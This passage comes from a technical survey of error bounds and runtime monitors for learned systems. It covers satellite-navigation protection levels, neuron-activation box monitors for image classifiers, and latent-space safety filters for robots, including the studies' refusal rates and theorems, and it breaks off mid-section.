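The typical horizontal error was smaller in the dense streets, but buildings blocked nearly 70 per cent of the sky, so the protection level was usually above 15 metres. The high protection level was partly justified, because the error reached 56 metres at one point. On the main road, the protection level reached the horizontal limit in 160 seconds of the drive, but all 160 were false alarms, because the largest error with a valid bound was 11.7 metres.

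Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler bound that multiplies the estimator's own standard deviation by a fixed factor of about 5.5 and doesn't allow for faults or biases. It raised horizontal availability on the main road from 87.7 to 93.0 per cent, but the error exceeded it once, by 2 centimetres. Because that is less than the uncertainty of the reference instrument, it doesn't prove the bound failed. Still, a bound meant to fail about once in 20 million uses should not come that close to failing in 1,310. They attribute this to ranging biases that persist from one second to the next, the kind of error that also distorted the Kalman filter's estimates in the water tank.

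They then added artificial faults. In one test, they shifted the signals of two satellites by 30 metres in opposite directions. The fault reached 97 per cent of its detection threshold and raised no alarm, but the horizontal error of 9.6 metres stayed within the protection level of 14.1 metres. The T in the formula allows for such undetected faults. In another test, shifts of up to 80 metres across the GPS satellites triggered an alarm after six seconds. The bounds held throughout, but six seconds would be too long for applications with a short time to alert, such as locating pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, for which Saleh and colleagues cite a limit of one second.

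The perfect record in the table is too short to confirm a risk as low as one in ten million. Even if every second were an independent trial, 2,551 successes would establish with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.12 per cent, which is more than 10,000 times the allowed risk. The seconds are not independent, and Hu and colleagues call their result a consistency check, not a validation. By the same calculation, confirming the freeway requirement would take 300 million hours of driving without a failure. Nobody can establish failure rates this low by testing the whole system, so the case has to rest on the error models and fault probabilities.

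### A neural network's position error

Gupta and Gao (2021), in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, tried to learn the error distribution of a neural network that finds a position from images, because such a network has no list of satellites with known fault rates. Their network compares a camera image with the view expected from an assumed position in a 3D map, and estimates how far off that position is, along with a variance.

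Gupta and Gao repeated this from 24 positions scattered around the one they wanted to check. They knew the offsets, so each output gave another estimate of the same error, and disagreement among the estimates was a sign that the network was unreliable there. They gave outlying estimates less weight, combined all 24 into one distribution, and took the protection level from its tails.

The test set the allowed risk at 1 per cent and used a drive in Karlsruhe that was not in the training data. The bounds failed about 1 per cent of the time sideways and lengthways and less often vertically, as intended. Bounds based on the network's own variance alone failed 5 per cent of the time in the first two directions, so the repeated estimates corrected an overconfidence in that variance.

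However, the method broke down when Gupta and Gao set the target risk below 1 per cent. Either the failure rate didn't fall to match, or the bounds became much wider and false alarms rose. False alarms were already common, which Gupta and Gao acknowledge as a shortcoming. The false-alarm rate was 0.47 sideways, 0.40 lengthways and 0.14 vertically, on a weighted measure that differs from a plain share of safe cases. A 1 per cent failure rate is also 100,000 times the LPV-200 budget and, at ten images a second, would mean a failed bound every ten seconds on average.

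This was an early attempt, and a better network might have narrower bounds, but small risks would still be hard to estimate. A few thousand test images contain dozens of one-in-a-hundred errors and almost certainly no one-in-ten-million errors, so the far tail of the distribution has to be extrapolated from an assumed curve.

### Heavy tails in satellite errors

The shape of the tail also matters for ordinary satellite signals, where engineers have far more data. Yan, Jin and colleagues examined three years of orbit and clock errors and found that most satellites produce large errors more often than a bell curve fitted to their typical errors predicts. A bell curve wide enough to overbound these errors greatly overstates how often moderate ones occur. Yan and colleagues (2025) instead used a mixture of bell curves that follows the real tail more closely.

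They simulated a day of positions at 288 places around the world, with the 35-metre vertical limit:

| | One bell curve | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| GPS only: normal operation | about 86% | 94.8% |
| GPS only: share of Earth with 95% availability | 15% | 89% |
| GPS and Galileo: normal operation | about 54% | over 92% |
| GPS and Galileo: share of Earth with 95% availability | 0% | 63% |

With a single bell curve as the overbound, adding the European Galileo satellites made the service less available, even though it doubled the number of satellites. Galileo's errors had especially heavy tails, so their overbounds were very wide. Earlier studies had predicted that the two systems together would support LPV-200 worldwide, but Yan and colleagues say those studies assumed Galileo errors much smaller than the real ones.

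So a better description of the errors can remove a lot of conservatism without relaxing the risk budget, but it isn't enough for a dependable service. The mixture achieves 99.5 per cent availability over only 8 per cent of the Earth with GPS and 4 per cent with both systems. With both systems, computing a single protection level took about a minute on a laptop, which is too slow for a warning due within seconds. A tighter overbound also leaves less room for error if the tail changes after the three years of data.

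### Fault probabilities for a neural network

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) applies the satellite method more directly to a neural network. The network marks the corners of a runway in a camera image, and a solver calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The method treats each corner as it would a satellite. Normal errors follow a bell curve, and anything worse, such as a misidentified corner, is a fault. Unlike a conformal set, the resulting bound explicitly allows for undetected faults and divides a risk budget among them.

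The method has to assume a limit on which corners can fail together. Some combinations of errors look exactly like a different aircraft position, so the monitor can't detect them, and without this limit the protection level would be infinite. Four corners give eight coordinates, and six are needed to determine position and orientation, so the monitor can cover a fault in only one corner at a time. If another instrument supplies the orientation, the monitor can cover faults in two corners at once.

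The probability of any larger fault must fit within the budget. If the budget is one in ten million and faults are independent, each corner can be badly wrong in at most about one in 7,700 images, because six different pairs of corners could fail together. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say that no calibrated fault model exists for such predictions, whereas satellite fault rates are based on historical monitoring data. They assume the same fault probability for every corner and leave measuring it to future work.

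They also assume that faults are independent, which seems harder to justify. A misidentified runway edge, one of their examples of a fault, could displace the corners at both ends. Using more markings would let the monitor cover more simultaneous faults, but glare or an unfamiliar runway could affect all the markings at once.

### Evidence for the word "integrity"

Networks can also estimate their own uncertainty, but these estimates do not replace a fault model. *Learning-Driven Channel Representation for Wireless Localization* (2026) warns that learned systems may report seemingly certain positions when their inputs differ from the training data. *Learning-Based Spectrum Cartography in Low Earth Orbit Satellite Networks* (2026) also warns against treating a learned weight as a calibrated uncertainty.

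Even a calibrated interval is not necessarily a protection level. Yan and colleagues (2026) list four kinds of assumption behind an integrity argument: the normal error models, the dependence between error sources, the fault modes, and the fault probabilities. A 99 per cent interval may have good evidence for its coverage but no support for assumptions about fault modes or fault probabilities. This is the case for Gupta and Gao's bounds, so "99 per cent error interval" would be a more accurate name.

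Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dead Reckoning*, set a practical standard for vehicles in road tunnels, where cameras and fibre-optic vibration sensors must replace lost satellite signals. They argue that developers should not speak of integrity until they have measured how often the bound contains the error, how often the system reports "safe" when it isn't, and how long warnings take. Until then, they would call the result only a "candidate" bound. They propose four stages of evidence: replaying recorded data, testing in a controlled tunnel, a trial in real traffic, and long-term monitoring of a working service. Only the last would support a claim about integrity risk.

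## Image classifiers: boxes around neuron activations

An image classifier assigns every image to one of the classes it learned in training. A network trained only on cars and trucks will label a photo of a dog as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. The hidden state is whether the chosen class is correct, and a single image provides none of the spare measurements that a satellite receiver uses to check for errors. Some researchers have therefore built monitors that record the range of values each neuron takes on the training images and warn when a new image produces a value outside that range.

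### Building and using the boxes

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, give the standard algorithm:

1. *Choose a layer*, usually near the output, where neurons respond to high-level features.
2. *Collect activations.* Run the network on the training images. For each image it classifies correctly, store the values of the layer's neurons under that image's class.
3. *Cluster.* Divide each class's stored values into groups of nearby points.
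4. *Store boxes.* For each group, record the smallest and largest value of every neuron.
5. *Enlarge* each box by a margin if the monitor raises too many false alarms.
6. *Test membership.* For a new image, check whether the neuron values fall inside any box of the predicted class. If they don't, warn.

Clustering matters because a single box can cover a lot of empty space. Suppose one class produces neuron values near (0, 0) and near (1, 1). A single box around both groups would also contain (0, 1), which is far from every training image, but two small boxes would leave it out.

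Storing a box takes two numbers per neuron, however many training images there are. Checking an image took less than a millisecond in Henzinger and colleagues' tests. They also tried "octagons", which add limits on pairs of neurons. Octagons fit the data more tightly, but boxes on four layers caught more errors than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms and in about a sixtieth of the time.

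### A two-neuron example

In an example from the same paper, a network has two inputs, a and b, and a layer of two neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(0.8b − 0.2a) and n₂ = ReLU(0.3a + 0.6b)

Nine training inputs belong to two classes, with one box for each class:

| Class | Inputs (a, b) | Neuron values (n₁, n₂) | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.6), (0.4, 0.6), (0.2, 0.7) | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | n₁ from 0.30 to 0.52, n₂ from 0.45 to 0.51 |
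| B | (0.7, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2), (0.7, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1), (0.9, 0.2) | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | n₁ from 0 to 0.04, n₂ from 0.27 to 0.39 |

Suppose the network assigns the new input (0.2, 0.8) to class A. The input produces neuron values of (0.60, 0.54), which are outside A's box, so the monitor issues a warning.

The input (0.2, 0.71) also triggers a warning, because its n₁ is 0.528. But it is almost identical to a training input, so this is probably a false alarm. Widening each range by 10 per cent about its centre raises the limit on n₁ to 0.531 and removes the warning.

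Now suppose the network assigns (1.2, 0) to class B. Its neuron values are (0, 0.36), which are inside B's box, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though no training input had an a above 0.9. The first neuron's weighted sum was −0.24, and ReLU turned it into zero, the same value that many familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce values at the monitored layer that are similar to those of familiar inputs.

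### Early tests on digits, clothes and traffic signs

The first monitors of this kind recorded only whether each neuron was on or off. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) stored every on–off pattern that occurred in training. Their monitor warned if a new pattern differed from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than a chosen number of neurons. They tested it on the MNIST handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19 per cent of the validation images. The last column of the table follows from that error rate and the other columns.

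| Neurons allowed to differ | Images that trigger a warning | Warnings that are real errors | Errors that trigger a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

A wider margin makes each warning more likely to indicate a real error, but the monitor then misses most of the errors. On German traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop-sign class. With a margin of three neurons, the monitor gave warnings on 4.58 per cent of images, and 54.5 per cent of those warnings indicated real errors.

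Henzinger and colleagues tested novelty detection by training networks on some of a dataset's classes and then showing them images from all of the classes. They used MNIST, pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs. One of their baselines rejected any image for which the network's confidence was below 0.9 or 0.99. This baseline did poorly when the network knew only a few classes, because the network's confidence tended towards 0 or 1 for unknown images as well as known ones. The on–off method took 48 seconds to build a monitor for MNIST, compared with 8 seconds for boxes, and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

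Henzinger and colleagues published their detection and false-alarm rates only as bar charts. They report that adding the known classes' test images to the boxes removed the false alarms, as it necessarily would, since a box always contains the images used to build it. They also report that detection often barely fell, which suggests that the boxes could grow to fit normal variation without admitting many novel images.

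*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) replaced the boxes with a simpler rule. The monitor counts the neurons whose values are within two standard deviations of their averages for the predicted class, and warns if there are too few. With the false-alarm rates matched, this rule mostly did as well as boxes or better, and it was clearly better on CIFAR-10. The two methods' detection rates ranged from roughly 65 to 95 per cent on MNIST and from roughly 10 to 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, depending on how many classes the network was trained to recognise. Hashemi and colleagues consider the low detection rates and frequent false alarms of both methods a problem for industrial use.

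The Gaussian rule probably succeeds because it tolerates a few neurons with unusual activations. A box monitor warns if even one neuron is slightly out of range, and its limits come from the most extreme training images.

### A margin with a proof

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) derives the margin from the size of the disturbance that the monitor should ignore, rather than guessing a fixed margin such as 10 per cent. The work was motivated by a laboratory race track, where tiny changes in lighting during the day set off false alarms.

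For each training input, the algorithm bounds the neuron values that can result when each input value changes by at most Δ. It computes these bounds with the same interval arithmetic that Xiang used for neural controllers, and builds the box around the bounds instead of the neuron values themselves.

If Δ is 0.02 in the two-neuron example, then for class A, n₁ can change by at most (0.2 + 0.8) × 0.02 = 0.02, and n₂ by at most (0.3 + 0.6) × 0.02 = 0.018. The box for class A becomes 0.28 to 0.54 for n₁ and 0.432 to 0.528 for n₂. The input (0.18, 0.72) is within Δ of a training input and has an n₁ of exactly 0.54, so the new box accepts it, although the box with the 10 per cent margin would have rejected it.

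Cheng proves that perturbing a training input by at most Δ in every coordinate cannot cause the monitor to warn. An engineer can also apply the perturbation at a hidden layer, and the guarantee then covers similar features instead of similar images.

The theorem does not show that the network classifies a perturbed image correctly when the monitor accepts it, or that the monitor will warn about images further away. In a deep network, interval arithmetic may give bounds so loose that the enlarged box accepts many novel images.

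On the race track, the proven margin reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent. Cheng reports that detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same, but gives no detection rates. Some other monitors in the study had no false alarms but hardly ever gave a warning.

### Boxes on larger networks

The original yes-or-no box has done badly in at least one later comparison. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) tuned several monitors on a digit classifier to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70 per cent of ordinary digits. The box monitor wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the digits and detected none of the photographs. A Gaussian monitor detected 99 per cent of the photographs but wrongly flagged about 29 per cent of the digits. The random search used for tuning may have found poor settings for the boxes.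 When the monitors were tuned to detect Japanese characters instead, the box monitor did better than the others on noisy and distorted digits, except inverted ones. On a CIFAR-10 network, the box monitor ran out of memory.

Newer versions replace the yes-or-no test with a score. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) count how many values fall outside the nearest box, or add up how far outside they are. For convolutional layers, which apply the same filters all over an image, they record each filter's highest and lowest response and the share of positions where it is active, rather than monitoring every neuron. An "aggregated" version computes the score for every class and weights each score by the network's confidence in that class.

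They tested these scores on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a random novel image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 50 is no better than guessing. "Far" images, such as close-ups of textures, are very different from the training classes, and "near" images are similar to them.

| Method | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near | ViT-B/16, far | ViT-B/16, near |
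|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box count, predicted class only | 91.8 | 75.5 | 90.5 | 82.0 |
| Box count, aggregated | 95.1 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 82.3 |
| Gaussian distance (Mahalanobis) | 74.3 | 55.4 | 92.6 | 79.0 |
| Gaussian distance, relative version | 86.4 | 77.0 | 92.6 | 80.1 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 90.2 | 71.1 | 90.8 | 74.1 |
| Output confidence | 85.2 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 73.5 |
| Rescaled activations (SCALE) | 96.5 | 81.4 | – | – |

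The aggregated box score beats the Gaussian and nearest-neighbour scores in three of the four columns and comes close in the fourth. SCALE, which isn't based on distance, beats the box score on ResNet-50. Boxes are therefore competitive again, at least in tests by the developers of the new version.

Near images would still be very hard for an overseer to detect. On ResNet-50, an aggregated score set to catch 95 per cent of them would also reject 66 per cent of ordinary photographs, compared with 22 per cent when set to catch the same share of far images.

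*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) drops the clusters and classes. It gives each neuron one range, which excludes the most extreme 0.1 or 1 per cent of values at each end, and counts the neurons outside their ranges. On a Swin-v2 ImageNet model with 17,664 monitored neurons, it scored 97 per cent at telling ordinary photographs from astronomy images and optical illusions, compared with 68 per cent for the best of three general-purpose anomaly detectors. But the astronomy images and illusions are very unlike ImageNet photographs, and the image tests include no Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score.

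These improvements weaken the original guarantee that a yes-or-no box never rejects an image used to build it. RangeAD leaves some of the data outside its ranges by design, and the aggregated score can be above zero even for a training image because it includes the boxes of other classes. The newer monitors are better detectors, but they work like point estimates with a threshold.

### Past behaviour and the hidden fact

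The interval for the water tank contains the true level, which the operator wants to know. A box contains the neuron values of past images, but it does not bound the hidden state or establish whether the new label is correct.

The guarantees of the original monitor and of Cheng's version limit false alarms but not missed alarms, which are more dangerous. A sound envelope of the true state would limit missed alarms.

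Henzinger and colleagues prove that if the boxes contain every possible input of the known classes, a warning means that the predicted class is wrong. No finite collection of images can show that this condition holds. Even if it holds, an image inside a box could still belong to another class, so they suggest running a second detector to catch such cases.

An overseer who infers from familiar neuron values that a label is correct has to assume that different kinds of image produce different values. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show how this assumption can fail in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the two produced very similar features, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images only 54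 per cent of the time. A box around the cats' features would probably accept many of the dogs.

Larger models reduce this problem slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, an advantage that no real monitor has. With the largest model they tried, it still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation on a hard ImageNet test. Their conclusion that no feature-based detector can remove this error is too strong, because they tested only linear classifiers on the last layer's features, and earlier layers may hold more information. But Yahiaoui and colleagues' results suggest that adding earlier layers has limited benefit. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, adding three earlier layers raised their score for far images from 83 to 90 per cent but lowered it for near images from 80 to 77.

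A monitor can also try to judge directly whether an output is correct. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that infers rules from neuron activations and uses them to tag a network's outputs as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Because the rules come from past cases, a "correct" tag is still a prediction.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains how boxes can support a sound guarantee about a network's output. When a network is too large to verify as a whole, engineers can try to prove that its later layers never produce an unsafe output from any neuron values inside the box. The monitor then checks that each image's values are inside. For a steering network, the proof might show that values inside the box never lead to a sharp left turn command. That guarantee would still hold on a road that turns sharply left, even though the car would then drive off the road.

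## Robots that plan in a learned latent space: safety filters and their refusals

An image monitor checks an input that has already arrived, but a robot must check an action before taking it, so it needs to predict what the action will do. For many accidents, such as spilling a bag of sweets, nobody can write down the equations for this prediction. Some robots therefore learn a *world model* from recorded images and actions. Its *encoder* compresses each image into a latent z, and its *transition model* predicts the next latent from the current one and a proposed action. A planner can then try out actions inside the model.

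A *safety filter* checks each planned action and either passes it or switches to a backup policy, such as braking. The hidden state is whether the robot could still avoid an accident after the action. Refusing a safe action is a false alarm, and enough false alarms will stop the robot from finishing its task.

### A safety value in the latent

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that learns what counts as a failure from labelled images. A classifier gives each latent a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failures. But once sweets are on the table it is too late to act, so the filter uses a *safety value*, the lowest margin the robot will reach if it does its best from now on:

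V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state that the transition model predicts after the action. A negative value means the robot will fail whatever it does. This calculation is reachability analysis run backwards from the failures.

Suppose a robot holds an open bag of sweets and the margin is 0.6. If it pulls quickly, the margin drops to 0.2. Nothing has spilled yet, but the sweets will spill whatever the robot does next, and the margin will fall to −0.5. The value after the quick pull is therefore min(0.2, −0.5) = −0.5. If the robot lifts slowly, the margin never falls below 0.4. A filter that requires a value above 0.3 allows the slow lift and refuses the quick pull.

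The latent state for Nakamura and colleagues' robot arm had about 98,000 numbers, too many to calculate V exactly, so a second network learned an approximate V by trial and error inside the world model, without causing more real accidents. In tests with an open bag of Skittles, a badly trained policy spilled some in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the bags in the training data.

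Nakamura and colleagues say their filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the learned value can each be wrong.

### Certificates that fail outside the latent

Even a correct proof about the latent is a proof about the model. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out what it takes to carry such a proof over to the real system when the model's predictions are slightly wrong. Suppose the latent's true rate of change differs from the predicted one by at most γ. Suppose also that a certificate φ is positive where the latent is safe, has a slope of at most L, and never falls faster than α·φ in the model. In the real system, then,

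dφ/dt ≥ −α·φ − L·γ

If φ falls to −L·γ/α, the right-hand side is zero and φ cannot fall further. The engineer can therefore allow for the prediction error with a margin of L·γ/α, which is 0.05 when L = 1, γ = 0.2 and α = 4.

This margin does not account for safety information that the encoder discards. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which the latent model is exact and the filter still fails. In a numerical example, the state consists of x₁ and x₂, the encoder keeps only x₁, and the system is safe while 1 − x₁ − 0.5·x₂ is at least zero. The controller holds x₁ at zero, while x₂ grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. If x₂ starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the system remains safe. If it starts at 0.1, the system becomes unsafe after about three seconds. The latent and the prediction error are zero throughout both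 runs, so no monitor that uses only latents and actions can tell them apart.

They also give the more physical example of a cart that balances a pole on a four-metre track. Their encoder kept the pole's angle and its rate of change but dropped the cart's position. Two runs with identical latents left the track at opposite ends, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0.

The states that share a latent form a *fibre*. Mootz and colleagues define the *fibre defect* as the largest drop in true safety from a reference state across a fibre. They prove that a certificate carries over if the engineer subtracts the defect as a second margin. The defect stays finite if the discarded quantity settles by itself, but it is infinite in the x₂ example.

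They then trained 60 encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra objective that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent. The extra objective cut the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The two estimated margins left room for a certificate with 29 of these 30 encoders, but with none of the 29 plain encoders that kept the cart on the track. Prediction error would have been a poor guide to which encoders left this room, since it was slightly higher on average for those with the extra objective. All 59 controllers in this comparison kept the cart on the track, so the extra objective improved what an engineer could hope to guarantee without visibly changing safety in the tests.

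An encoder can also lack safety information because the sensor never supplied it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary camera, but lifted it every time with an infrared camera added.

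A routine accuracy check might not have revealed this problem. A classifier on the ordinary camera's latent was right about overheating 87 per cent of the time. But most moments were safe, and with the safe and unsafe classes weighted equally, its accuracy was only 63 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

Kim and colleagues also trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. This version did not need an infrared camera at run time and lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it often did so early and at inconsistent temperatures. It had apparently learned that lifting helps, but not how to tell when it was necessary.

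### Uncertainty as a hazard

A world model can also be wrong because its training data contain nothing like the current situation. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car whose world model was trained on data that never showed the car entering one of the forbidden regions. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place instead.

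The UNISafe filter treats high uncertainty about the next latent as a failure. Several networks predict the next latent, and the filter scores how much they disagree. It counts a latent as a failure if the classifier labels it one or if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. The safety value accounts for both kinds of failure, so the backup policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known accidents.

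Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on familiar runs, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one. The guarantees for boxes around neuron activations also cover only false alarms.

The filter was tested on a simulated arm from 1,000 random starting positions. The arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

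| Failures the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and uncertainty (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with a score that also counts ordinary noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter for known failures, but it overrode about five times as many actions. The filter in the last row, which counted ordinary noise as uncertainty, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

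Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded runs on a real robot arm playing Jenga, all of which had ended with the tower collapsing. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. A person steering the arm could still tilt and pull out blocks, and UNISafe intervened when the movements became erratic. Seo and colleagues claim a statistical guarantee only for detecting unfamiliar predictions, not for the whole filter.

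The networks can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that long imagined sequences in a widely used type of world model drift towards familiar parts of the latent space. Disagreement between the networks then shrinks even as the predictions move further from reality.

### A radius that follows the errors

Once the robot has acted, a new image arrives and it can check its prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, published a filter in September that uses this check directly. At each step it does the following:

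1. Measure the distance between the latent it predicted and the latent the encoder infers from the new image, and add this error to a record.
2. Choose a radius from the recorded errors.
3. Predict the latent that the planned action would lead to, and take every latent within the radius of it.
4. Search this set for the lowest safety value, and pass the action only if that value is above the threshold.

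The filter thus replaces a point estimate of the next latent with an envelope. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *From Points to Sets*, in a small test where a drone had to carry a hanging load through a gate. The drone got through without a collision in 5 of 5 attempts when the filter used the worst case over a set of possible states, 1 of 5 when it used a single state, and 2 of 5 when it used a single state with a fixed safety margin.

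Cao and Bansal choose the radius by *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed for data whose distribution keeps changing. Split conformal prediction fixes the miss rate α at the start. The adaptive method uses a working value αₜ instead, sets the radius to cover a share 1 − αₜ of the recorded errors, and updates αₜ after every step:

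αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ·(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the next set, and each hit raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

The guarantee holds because αₜ always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. If it falls below 0, the radius becomes infinite, so the next step can't be a miss and αₜ rises. If it goes above 1, the set becomes empty, so the next step must be a miss and αₜ falls. Its total change over T steps is λ times the difference between αT and the number of misses, so the share of misses can differ from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT), which is 17/T with these settings. The proof makes no assumptions about the data, not even exchangeability.

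The guarantee limits the long-run error rate but doesn't cover any particular step. After 1,000 steps the miss rate can be at most 21.7 per cent. After 100 steps, or about seven seconds on Cao and Bansal's real robot, it can be as high as 37 per cent, and all the misses could come just before an accident. A radius that was infinite on four steps out of five and zero on the fifth would satisfy the guarantee but be useless.

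An infinite radius would also make the filter refuse everything, so Cao and Bansal cap it, using split conformal prediction on whole runs to calibrate the cap. An error falls outside the capped set only if it exceeds the adaptive radius or the cap, so they add the two miss rates in their theorem. With the settings for their simulated arm, at least 95 per cent of runs have no more than 30 per cent, plus the 17/T, of their errors outside the set. For the real arm, the figures are 45 per cent of errors in at least 75 per cent of runs. The theorem also holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, which they may no longer do once the filter intervenes. It covers only errors in the latent, so an accident is still possible if the safety value is wrong. Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

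The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In one, a simulated car reached a slippery patch and moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away from an obstacle, but it crashed under the rival filters. The predictions of the networks in UNISafe, one of those rivals, still agreed with each other. Another rival, proposed by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), adapts its threshold to the mismatch between the learned safety value and the value its training equation implies. Both values came from the same wrong model, so the mismatch was zero for several steps.

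In another test, a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the images reached the world model ten steps late, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the next best filter. On a simulated arm with similar mismatches, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished, while Cao and Bansal's filter succeeded most often. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per decision, twice as long as the others but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

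The measured error compares the predicted latent with the observed latent, not with the true state. If the encoder drops the cart's position, both latents lack it, and the error can stay at zero while the cart rolls off the track.

### The overlap theorem

Missing information also causes false alarms. In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. They tested two filters, one that used only the camera and one that also used a touch sensor. Both were calibrated on 50 recorded spills to let through at most 12 per cent of the motions that cause a spill. When the bottle was full, each filter let the arm pour in 7 of 50 trials. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter refused 82 per cent of the time and the filter with the touch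 sensor refused 40 per cent.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) showed how to count such forced refusals from recorded data. Each recorded *transition* is a situation plus the action the robot took in it. A transition is a hazard if the backup policy could not have prevented a failure afterwards, and safe otherwise. Because a continuous latent almost never repeats exactly, the paper groups transitions with similar latents and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

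**Theorem.** Any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse at least the overlap share of the recorded safe transitions. One such filter refuses exactly that share.

**Proof.** Let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. A filter that accepts no hazard must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, including all aⱼ safe transitions in it. The sum of aⱼ over those cells, divided by the total number of safe transitions, is the overlap, so the filter refuses at least this fraction of safe transitions. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

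For example, suppose 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards fall into four cells:

| Cell | Safe | Hazards | Decision if no miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 20 | 5 | Refuse |
| C | 10 | 1 | Refuse |
| D | 0 | 14 | Refuse |

Thirty of the 100 safe transitions share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 30 per cent and the filter has to refuse all 30. An overseer who can tolerate missing one hazard in 20 could accept cell C, which would cut the refusals to 20. With these cells, no threshold can do better at that miss rate. Reducing refusals further would need an encoder that separates the safe transitions in cell B from the hazards.

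The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With a single cell it would be 100 per cent, and with a separate cell for every transition it would be zero. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but its value on its own means little.

### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of giving a filter its safety information:

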